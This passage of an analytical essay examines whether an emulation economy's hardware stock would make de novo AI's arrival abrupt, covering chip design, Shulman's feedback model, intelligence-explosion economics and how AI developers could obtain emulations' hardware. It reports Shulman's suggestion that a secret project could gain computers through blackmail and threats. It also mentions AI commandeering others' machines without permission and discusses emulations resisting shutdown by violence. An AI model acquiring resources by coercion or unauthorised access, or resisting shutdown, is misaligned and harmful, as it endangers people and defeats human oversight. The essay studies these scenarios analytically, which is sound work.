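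The main difference is in the arithmetic. In the reference case, an emulation performs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second across 20,000 chips, which is 1.5% to 5% of what the matrix units on those chips could do. Since emulations can't use the matrix units, a company designing chips purely for emulations would leave them out.

AI could still run on chips without matrix units. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 28 to 280 tokens a second, a human-speed AI worker would need between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A chip with just enough arithmetic for emulations might supply 3 × 10¹³ operations a second. If the software achieved a tenth of that peak, each worker would need between 1 and 56 chips, not counting the computation needed to read long documents. Removing the matrix units would make AI slower and more expensive, but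 the same machines could still run several hundred times as many AIs as emulations.

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of firing neurons in their circuits, would probably be worse for AI. They save energy by computing only when a neuron fires, but the matrix arithmetic in a language model keeps far more of the hardware busy. Storage would also be a problem. If each of the 128 billion synapses in Intel's Hala Point held one byte, storing Kimi K3's weights would take 11 of these machines.

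Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain modelers have moved from specialized supercomputers to general-purpose graphics chips, one of which can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system. The first emulations would probably run on similar chips, since their software would keep changing and a custom design could be out of date before the chips were made. Once the software stabilized and owners were spending trillions of dollars a year on hardware, designing chips for emulations alone would be well worthwhile. The stock of hardware might therefore become less suitable for AI as it grew.

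### Running an AI and training one

The comparison so far has assumed that someone has already trained the AI. Carlsmith illustrates how much computation training adds with an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. However, developers only need to train a model once, and can then copy the weights as often as they like.

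Training and running also benefit from different hardware. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia's Rubin system delivers up to twice the performance of its predecessor in training, but more than ten times as much agent work per watt. Chips designed for emulations would slow large training runs most, because those runs depend heavily on matrix arithmetic. If each of the reference case's 20 billion chips had 1.5% to 5% of an H100's matrix performance, together they would equal 300 million to a billion H100s for training. That is still 7 to 25 times the 40 million H100-equivalents assumed for the end of 2026, provided the links between chips were fast enough.

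Training would create a hardware overhang even without emulations. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that if something like a language model reaches human level, the machines that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at once. To find what emulations add, we can compare the emulations' hardware with what developers would have needed for training anyway. Suppose that training takes 20 million H100-equivalents and each finished AI needs 10. The training machines alone could run 2 million AIs, and a fully suitable emulation stock could run 2 billion, a thousand times as many. But developers in an emulation economy might use far more hardware for training because it was available. If they used a tenth of the stock, the training machines could run 200 million AIs, and taking over the rest would multiply that by only ten.

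## Why would a large stock of hardware make the arrival of AI more abrupt?

A large stock of machines could speed up the takeoff in two ways. The owners could run a huge number of AIs as soon as the software worked, and those AIs could then do research that improved the software. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, treats these as separate questions. An initial jump from surplus hardware and explosive self-improvement can each happen without the other.

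### More copies on the first day

Bostrom expects growth to be slower when it depends on building computers or factories than when it uses existing machines. In the most extreme scenarios, an AI with a reserve of such machines could double its abilities within seconds.

In the earlier example, developers could run 2 million AIs on their training machines and 2 billion on the reference case's stock. Without the surplus, they would have to wait for new chips to get from 2 million to 2 billion, which would take a little over seven years if the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year. By Grace's measure, the surplus would cause a seven-year discontinuity in the number of AIs.

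That figure is probably too high, because AI software also gets cheaper to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. Even at 9-fold a year, the price would fall a thousandfold in just over three years. At Hanson's monthly doubling, an emulation economy could also build a thousand times as many chips in ten months.

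Surplus hardware would also remove one reason the takeoff might be slow. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely, but he doesn't rule out a slow one. One of his reasons is that the first human-level AI might need an expensive supercomputer and arrive after computers have stopped getting cheaper. In the reference case, the hardware could run 4 million copies of an AI even if each copy needed 5,000 H100-equivalents.

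If the owners chose to run fewer AIs, but at 50 times human speed, each one would do a year's thinking in about a week.

Two billion AIs would be an enormous workforce, but each might still be no cleverer than a person. The speed of the takeoff from there would depend on how fast they could improve the software.

### Shulman's feedback model

Carl Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay on Hanson's blog, describes this kind of feedback for emulations. The feedback begins once a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay a person. From then on, the project is short of computers rather than experts. A few thousand people would still be making good progress at that point, so Shulman expects millions of emulated engineers to progress much faster.

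The model has three quantities. Accumulated research, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the software. Hardware, h, is the amount of computing available, which Shulman treats as fixed in the short run. Efficiency, e, is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as research accumulates:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman doesn't specify e(s), and one reader responded by asking for equations. A simple choice is e = c·s^a, where c is a constant and a measures how strongly the software responds to research. Doubling the accumulated research multiplies efficiency by 2^a. Starting from s₀, there are three cases:

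- If a is below 1, s = [s₀^(1−a) + (1−a)hct]^(1/(1−a)). Research keeps accumulating, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At a = 0.5, the workforce grows by the same number of researchers every year.
- If a equals 1, s = s₀ exp(hct). Growth is exponential, and every doubling takes ln 2/(hc).
- If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and s reaches infinity at t = s₀^(1−a)/((a−1)hc). Something would obviously stop the process before then.

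For example, suppose people have already put 10,000 researcher-years into the software, and the available machines can run 10,000 researchers. The table shows how long the software would take to become 10 or 1,000 times as efficient on those machines and on a thousand times as many.

| Value of a | 10 times as efficient | 1,000 times as efficient | 10 times, with 1,000 times the hardware | 1,000 times, with 1,000 times the hardware |
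|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 years | 2,000 years | 6.6 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years | 20 hours | 2.5 days |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 1.8 years | 9 hours | 16 hours |

Hardware appears in the solutions only as h multiplied by t. A thousand times as much hardware therefore makes every phase a thousand times shorter, but whether growth speeds up or slows down depends only on a. In the top row, progress slows throughout, yet with the larger stock the software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in two years. People might well call that abrupt, although the growth is not explosive. In the bottom row, the software achieves the same gain in under two years even with the smaller stock.

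Shulman makes a stronger claim about hardware. He says that steady doubling requires a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, and that ten times that amount brings "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". In the equation, however, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling if a equals 1. Shulman's statement is correct if "steady doubling" means doubling at a particular pace, such as once a year. Ten times the hardware would then shorten the doubling time from a year to about five weeks, but it would stay constant after that.

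The essay also suggests that diminishing returns may use up the gains when the hardware base is small, whereas feedback causes an intelligence explosion when it is large. The equation doesn't support this either, because *a* already accounts for diminishing returns. Hardware matters in another way if human researchers are still contributing, because the equation becomes ds/dt = H + h × e(s), where H is the number of people. With little hardware, people do most of the work and feedback has little effect. With more hardware, Bostrom's crossover, after which machines do most of the work, comes sooner.

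### From emulation software to de novo AI

Shulman was writing about emulations that improve emulation software. Extending the model to de novo AI changes the starting point, because emulations might have been researching de novo AI for years before it arrived. Further progress would then have to build on a much larger stock of past work.

Suppose that 10,000 of the reference case's million emulations had spent ten years on AI research, making 100,000 researcher-years. If AIs took over those emulations' machines at an efficiency gap of 2,000, 20 million AI researchers would match that work in less than two days. With 10 million emulations and the same share in research, there would be ten times as much past work and ten times as many AI researchers, so matching it would take just as long. The size of the hardware stock therefore makes no difference here, and the efficiency gap determines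 how abrupt the change is. A larger stock would matter more if AI researchers could also take over machines from emulations in other jobs.

A world without emulations could see a similar jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing OpenAI uses to run models could support about 20 million expert-level AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if each took about as much computing to run as today's models. Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so the workforce would grow by a factor of thousands in either world. The main difference is that the emulation world would start with a larger workforce.

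### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Economists now study this feedback with models that are close relatives of Shulman's. (Tom Davidson's 2023 framework was an early one.) In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E is proportional to A, and progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. When λ is 1, r is the same as Shulman's a.

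Most estimates of r are above 1, but they are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but in two of them the 90% interval extends well below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. However, computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. If so, as Chan and colleagues point out, r would be lower in a period when computing power stayed fixed.

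Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. But the averages include a λ of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most models assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

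Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident that growth would accelerate. For growth to accelerate in the model, AI software must become more efficient quickly enough and take over new kinds of research task quickly enough. The second condition probably holds. The return on efficiency, which corresponds to r, is estimated at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Growth becomes explosive in 49% of the simulations.

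AI doesn't yet seem to sustain the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI ability in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that figure has been rising.

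With r this uncertain, it is quite possible that growth wouldn't be explosive, and in that case extra hardware would save the most time. It may save less than in Shulman's model, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses an equation in which the rate of progress is proportional to C^λ, where C is the amount of computing. If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as much hardware makes research only about 32 times faster.

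Tasks that AI can't do would limit the benefit further. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited hardware makes research only about six times as productive as it is with human researchers alone. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Emulations would raise this limit, because they could do anything a human researcher can, and an employer could copy the best of them. A de novo AI with serious gaps in its abilities might therefore speed up research more in an emulation economy than in ours.

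### Steps that take time

In Shulman's equation, every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, researchers have to design a new system, train it and put it to work before they benefit from it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be much faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each cycle.

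More hardware might make each generation a bigger improvement without making it arrive sooner. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more. If a new generation takes exactly three months and the starting point is the same as in the table, the smaller stock of machines does 2,500 researcher-years of work in that time, and the larger one does 2.5 million. The table compares the next generation's efficiency with the current one's.

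| Value of a | Smaller stock | 1,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 1.25 times | 251 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 4,000 times |

A fixed generation time rules out the table's times of a few hours, but the jump from one generation to the next becomes far larger. Surplus hardware could therefore make the takeoff more discontinuous even if it couldn't make it much shorter. Some cycles are also quicker than a full training run, because developers can improve a model they have already trained, or the software that connects it to its tools.

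These numbers depend on 10 million researchers being able to work for three months without getting in each other's way or waiting for results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) doubts that this is possible. Trammell gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. More chips let AI researchers run more experiments at once, but they need faster chips or better methods to finish any one experiment sooner.

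A million AI researchers also need enough useful work for all of them. They have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell argues that with any given set of tools and methods, only so many researchers can work together productively. The standard models still hold if that limit rises as fast as the number of researchers. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, or the growth rate increases once and growth doesn't accelerate further.

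Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and notes directly. But they also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. An emulation economy would already have organized large teams of copies, and some of its methods would probably work for AIs, so it might use a sudden supply of AI researchers better than today's companies could.

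### Experiments need computing too

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing an idea may take far more computing than coming up with it. If the amount of computing stays fixed, adding researchers eventually just lengthens the queue for experiments. Many economists and AI researchers therefore doubt that better software alone could cause an explosion.

How soon this happens depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a standard formula from economics:

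Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing for experiments and L is research labor, all set to 1 at today's level. When ρ is negative, adding researchers can't raise the pace above a certain limit without more computing. The table shows that limit and the effect of a thousand times as many researchers.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's computing | Speed with 1,000 times the researchers |
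|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6 times | 5 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 18 times |
| 0 | no maximum | 32 times |

Epoch AI used the estimate in the top row, economists' ρ of about −0.4 for labor and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that an explosion in AI software would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought answers that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing data come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and they show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and improve the software so that each experiment needs less compute. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the limit would hardly matter at first but might matter a lot later.

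Data from AI companies haven't settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024 as the relative prices of the two changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labor can readily replace computing and below 1 if each needs the other. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing by its total amount, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. An intelligence explosion is plausible if the first estimate is right and very unlikely if the second is.

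The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 in which experiments used nine times as much as the final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Forethought also makes a good point against the second estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, apparently without slowing progress.

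Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year, despite the bottleneck. For less extreme outcomes, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that such an explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into one.

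All these forecasts hold computing fixed, but the argument about emulations is that much more of it would suddenly become available for AI. In Forethought's formula, a thousand times as many researchers with a thousand times as much computing for experiments make progress a thousand times faster, whatever the value of ρ. The additional computing raises the speedup from 5-fold to 1,000-fold if ρ is −0.4, but only from 32-fold to 1,000-fold if ρ is 0. Surplus hardware therefore makes the biggest difference if sceptics are right that computing is the bottleneck.

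Developers would have to divide the machines between AIs and experiments, but there would be enough for both. In the reference case, half of the stock would run a billion AIs, leaving 10 billion H100-equivalents for experiments. The benefit would be smaller if only near-frontier experiments were informative and developers used the extra hardware to train larger models. If the compute used for each training run and the total compute for experiments both grew a thousandfold, developers could run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

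## Would hardware that emulations are already using be available to AI?

AI developers would find very little spare capacity, because emulations would already be using the hardware. Emulations are software, so their owners could copy them in minutes, and Bostrom expects a population of digital minds to grow until it has used up all the available hardware. The calculations so far ignore this and assume that developers could use the emulations' machines as soon as the AI worked.

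The hardware would also be expensive to rent. Bostrom argues in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* that in a competitive market, investors would bid up the price of existing computers until running one more emulation cost about as much as that emulation earned. If an emulation earned $200 an hour and its hardware rented for $150, somebody would rent more hardware to run another copy, and this would keep pushing up rents until the profit was gone.

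### Outbidding an emulation

The trouble with this objection is that an AI developer could afford a much higher rent. The most that anyone can pay for a chip is:

highest affordable rent = worker's hourly earnings / chips per worker

In the reference case, an emulation uses 20,000 H100-equivalents. If it earns $200 an hour, its owner can pay at most 1 cent per chip-hour, and competition pushes the rent up to that level. The table compares that rent with what an AI's owner could pay.

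| Worker | H100-equivalents needed | Earnings per hour | Highest affordable rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 20,000 | $200 | 1 cent |
| AI, efficiency gap of 200 | 100 | $200 | $2 |
| AI, efficiency gap of 2,000 | 10 | $200 | $20 |
| AI that earns a tenth as much | 100 | $20 | 20 cents |
| AI on chips that suit it badly | 1,000 | $200 | 20 cents |

If the efficiency gap is 200, the AI's owner can offer 200 times the going rent. Even an AI that is a poor worker can compete for the hardware. If it needs 100 H100-equivalents, it can match the emulation's bid by earning $1 an hour.

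An AI developer with no rivals would need to offer only a little more than the emulations' 1 cent, far less than $2. Bostrom similarly notes that if only one project had mastered digital minds, it might get its computing below the competitive price. Once several developers had the software, they would bid against each other, and most of the gain would go to the owners of the hardware.

As AIs took over, wages and rents would depend on employers' total spending on digital workers. If 200 million AIs replaced the reference case's million emulations and total spending stayed the same, each AI would earn $1 an hour and the rent would still be 1 cent. An emulation in the same job would also earn $1 but would cost $200 to run. If total spending instead rose twentyfold, each AI would earn $20 an hour, the rent would rise to 20 cents, and the emulation would cost $4,000. In both cases, an emulation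 competing directly with an AI would earn 1/200 of what its hardware cost.

Some emulations could keep running on their hardware. Those whose work an AI couldn't do might earn enough to pay even a much higher rent, especially if the economy had become richer. An emulation that owned its machines could also refuse to leave, but at 20 cents per chip-hour, it would give up $4,000 an hour in rent on its 20,000 chips. It might well choose to think at half speed and rent out half of its capacity.

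### How fast could a project expand?

A project with little money could start small and reinvest. Suppose it has $1 million and pays 1 cent per chip-hour, and each AI needs 100 H100-equivalents and earns $200 an hour. Customers pay at the end of each month. In the first month the project can run about 1,400 AIs, which earn $200 million. In the second it can run 280,000, which use 0.14% of the world's machines and earn $40 billion. That is more than a quarter of what a million emulations earn in a month, so wages would start to fall and the calculation would no longer hold. If each AI earned a tenth as much, reaching this stage would take three or four months instead of two.

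Real businesses don't grow like this, even when they are short of computing and have eager customers. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing was expected to rise from around $3 billion to $6 billion the following quarter. Demand from Anthropic and OpenAI probably helped push up the price of a chip-hour by about 30% that year. However, Anthropic was bidding against AI companies with similar technology, and couldn't pay hundreds of times what these rivals could. Employers in an emulation economy would also be used to hiring digital workers, so they might take on AIs faster than today's companies do.

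Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* considers how a project with working emulations might get hardware, and most of the methods would work for AI too. The project could sell music, games or books online through an existing company, without revealing their origin, and spend the revenue on more computing. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server farms. It could prove anonymously that its technology worked by immediately writing a long original text on any subject they requested. Shulman suggests it might win these people over with promises or arguments, or resort to blackmail and threats.

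Borrowing would be simpler. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book of blog posts and comments mostly from 2008, includes an exchange about whether the first project's profits would give it a lasting lead. Hanson argued that profits are just wealth, and anyone else with wealth can also invest in research. The economist James Miller added that a rival expecting long-term profits could raise all the money it needed from investors. By the same reasoning, an AI developer wouldn't have to wait to build up its own earnings.

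Shulman replied that lenders need to trust the courts to enforce repayment. A company that had caused an intelligence explosion might be too powerful for any court, so its creditors would have to rely on it to repay voluntarily. Asking for a loan could also alert the government, which might seize the technology. A project that wanted to stay secret would therefore have to grow more slowly than one that could borrow openly. But if investors already expected AI to replace emulations, they would probably compete to lend.

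A project might need a large stock of machines for only a short time. Miller pointed out that cloud providers can quickly move hardware between tasks, and estimated that $300 million could rent $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours. Prices in 2026 make his estimate look conservative. At the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes reports, $300 million would rent about 110,000 H100s for a thousand hours, and buying that many at New Carlisle's $50,000 each would cost $5.5 billion. But Miller was counting on off-peak capacity, and an emulation economy would have less of it, since emulations could work through the night and their owners would fill any quiet hours with other copies.

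### Contracts

A deal in May 2026 shows how quickly a large stock of machines can change users. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that within the month it would have the use of all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts this as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 15 emulations in the reference case. Capacity that suppliers still had to bring online would take longer. The same announcement lists nearly a gigawatt from Amazon by the end of the year, and capacity from Google and Broadcom that would start to arrive in 2027.

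The machines may have been easy to give up. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the company was training its own next model at a newer site, Colossus 2. The deal therefore shows that a new user can take over machines within weeks, but not that a high bid can displace a user who still wants them.

Rental contracts could affect how soon AIs got the hardware that emulations were using. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If emulations' owners rented on similar terms, a data center could replace the emulations with AIs in about three months. Even under a three-year lease that couldn't be canceled, the employer holding the lease would be paying 1 cent for chips that could earn $2, and would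 have a strong incentive to run AIs on them or sublet them to someone who would. Long leases would therefore affect who got the profit more than how long the emulations stayed, unless the leases prohibited a change of use.

### Who owns the machines

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

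Leading AI developers often rent their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both owned very little of the hardware. A developer that rents has to persuade an owner to rent it more hardware before it can expand. Google owns its machines and can reassign some of them itself, although about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers.

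If ownership were this concentrated in an emulation economy, one owner could change the use of a very large number of machines with a single decision. A company with a quarter of the reference case's stock would have 5 billion H100-equivalents. Even if it left half of them to its customers, the rest could run 25 million AIs.

An outside developer would have a harder time if one company controlled nearly all the hardware. The company could refuse to rent, or it could charge close to the full $2 per chip-hour, which would leave the developer little to reinvest. It would have less reason to refuse once it had AI software of its own. If there were many owners, the developer would need many separate agreements, but no single refusal would matter much. Each owner could earn more by renting to the developer, whatever the others did, and competition between owners would keep the early rent close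 to 1 cent.

A government could get hardware without outbidding anyone. Shulman argues that a state-backed project could receive a large share of the country's server farms. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalize any project that seems close to a takeoff. Five companies with 71% of the hardware would be much easier to take over than thousands of small owners. The state would lose the work of the emulations it displaced, but it wouldn't have to displace many at first.

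Hanson thought that Shulman was too quick to expect seizures and conflict. Hanson expected firms and countries to adopt emulations for profit, as they do other technologies that lower costs. Most of the hardware may change hands this way in peacetime. But a government that believed a rival was about to gain millions of AI researchers would have reasons to act besides profit.

An AI, or the people running it, might also use machines without permission. Bostrom mentions commandeering networks of other people's computers as a possibility in some scenarios. The argument that AI would displace emulations doesn't depend on unauthorized use.

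### Evicting the emulations

An emulation whose owner stops paying for its hardware stops running. Hanson and Shulman disagreed about whether emulations would accept this. Shulman imagined a Google server farm with millions of programmers, all copies of one person, Alice, who specialize in one programming language. A new language then replaces theirs, and copies of another person, Bob, can do the work for less. The Alices know that Google is about to evict them all. Shulman asked whether they would comply, or would use politics and violence to stay alive, perhaps with help from other emulations who expected to be next.

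Hanson replied that many human societies have accepted early death, slavery and extreme inequality, usually without a totalitarian government, and that emulations in a poor and competitive economy could develop a similar attitude. He also suggested ways employers could make revolts less likely. They could build devices into the hardware to track and disable emulations whose lease had ended, choose people who had never rebelled even in simulated tests, and make an emulation's fellow copies responsible for switching it off. They could also introduce replacements gradually, spread out copies that would become obsolete at the same time, and train each group of copies for several occupations so that some of them would survive.

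Several of these methods would fail if the replacement were de novo AI. When Bobs replace Alices, most other emulations keep their jobs, and the Alices who trained for something else live on. A general-purpose AI would threaten nearly every occupation at once, so a copy could no longer console itself that others like it would continue, and emulations with very different jobs would have the same reason to resist. Emulations would also be running the data centers, the police and much of the government.

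Shulman also objected to Hanson's position that if employers could control emulations well enough for whole groups to accept deletion, a government could use the same control to build a loyal population and take over the world. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking a worker's history are ordinary business practices that fall far short of what a totalitarian world government would need. Either kind of control, though, would make it easier to switch hardware from emulations to AI.

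In some jobs, owners could free hardware for AI without evicting any emulations. Bostrom describes emulations that live for a single subjective day. Their owner starts a well-rested copy each morning and deletes it when it gets tired. To use the machines for AI, the owner could choose not to start the next day's copies. Emulations with long careers would be harder to remove, because they would have years of memories to lose and time to organize.

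Owners could also buy off resistance. Hanson suggests they might have to guarantee emulations a retirement, possibly an endless one in a slow and cheap virtual world. This wouldn't take much hardware. If a thousand retired emulations took turns on 20,000 chips, each would live at a thousandth of normal speed. A million of them would need 20 million H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the reference case's stock, plus cheap storage for the minds waiting their turn. Even at 20 cents per chip-hour, each retired emulation would cost only $4 an hour. The emulations would have to trust owners to keep the promise once they were no longer useful. Hanson expects societies that could avoid such promises to have a competitive advantage.

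The law might protect emulations better. Bostrom thinks that they or their biological supporters may organize to restrict copying or set a minimum wage, and they could campaign for limits on AI in the same way. He considers it equally possible that early restraint would give way as competition increased. The prospect of earning 200 times as much from the same machines would put pressure on any ban on AI. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because the hardware for one emulation could secretly run 200 AIs. A country that did enforce a ban would still have to worry about countries that didn't.

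Emulations who controlled the government and the data centers might still keep most of the hardware for years. They would find it much harder to prevent an abrupt start, because even if AIs were only 200 times as efficient as emulations, 1% of the machines could run twice as many AIs as there were emulations.

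## Would plentiful computing bring AI sooner instead of more suddenly?

The estimates so far assume that AI arrives after a large stock of hardware has been built. But plentiful computing might also help developers finish the software sooner, and AI would then arrive before the stock grew so large. A surplus builds up only while AI software lags behind hardware, so its size depends on how long an emulation economy would go without de novo AI.

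### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument that cheap hardware will soon lead to AI. According to this argument, computers will match the brain's processing power within a few decades, the software will follow within another two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

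Critics usually dispute the step from more hardware to better software, and Sandberg partly agrees with them in his blog post about the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). More computing had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better algorithms often seemed to help more. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and computer science had grown to twenty times as many people, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg suggests that progress depends on rare ideas and on experiments that people have to do in order. If so, 10,000 researchers probably can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten.

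If hardware is the limit, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing for it. That AI will fill one of the world's largest machines, leaving little room for copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If ideas are the limit, hardware will keep improving long after it could have run such an AI:

growth in hardware during the lag = 2^(length of lag / doubling time)

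If hardware doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold over a ten-year lag. If it doubles every nine months, as AI computing capacity does today, it grows about 10,000-fold. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that AI will arrive either early and gradually or late and sharply. Sandberg finds it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival.

An early arrival might not stay gradual, though. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can use better AI software for AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and build. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which software alone could cause an explosion. In their model, software quality A improves at a rate proportional to A^φ times research effort to the power λ. If labor can't readily replace computing, growth explodes only if φ is above 1, which is a demanding condition because a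 constant team of human researchers could then cause an explosion too. If labor can readily replace computing, φ + λ only has to be above 1. Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case therefore requires computing to be a bottleneck for AI research as well as for running the AI.

### Replacing ideas with computing

An emulation economy would probably have enough hardware to run de novo AI but lack the ideas needed to build it. If an emulation needs 2,000 times as much computing as such an AI, the machines that ran the first emulation could have run 2,000 of the AIs instead. If nobody has built one by then, either the software or the computing needed to train it must be missing.

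Developers with enough computing might be able to find the software by brute force. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimate the computing needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They assume about 10²⁵ neurons in all animals alive at one time, a billion years of evolution, and a simulation that finishes in a year. This takes 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, depending on the detail of the neuron model. Multiplying their inputs gives about 10³⁴ at the low end, so the 10³¹ figure makes brute force look easier than their assumptions imply. They think a well-designed search could avoid much of evolution's wasted effort, but can't say whether it would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

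The table compares their lowest figure with the reference case's stock, counting 67 trillion operations a second for each H100-equivalent.

| Stock of hardware | Total FLOPS | Compared with 10³¹ | If better search saves five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case, 20 billion H100-equivalents | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 million times too small | 75 times too small |
| After ten doublings | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 7,300 times too small | 14 times larger than needed |
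| After twenty doublings | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 7 times too small | 14,000 times larger than needed |

Unless it is very efficient, a brute-force search looks hopeless at the start of an emulation economy, though it might become feasible later. At the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, even twenty doublings would leave the stock of hardware too small by a factor of about 70 trillion. Evolution may also have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that their own planet produced intelligence, even if almost no other planet did, so a faithful rerun of evolution might not produce it again.

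A successful search would bring AI sooner, but AI would still arrive abruptly, because searching for it takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a project searches with 200 million H100-equivalents, 1% of the reference case's hardware, and finds an AI that needs 10 to run. The search machines alone could then run 20 million copies, about 20 for every emulation.

### Learning from a working brain

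*Why early singularities are softer* suggests that emulations could also reveal enough about thinking to set off AI development. Sandberg considers this relatively good news, because AI would then arrive early, while hardware was still scarce. For example, if the insight came when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1,000 emulations, the same hardware could run 2 million AIs that needed 10 H100-equivalents each. The world already had about that much hardware at the end of 2025, so emulation would have added nothing to the surplus.

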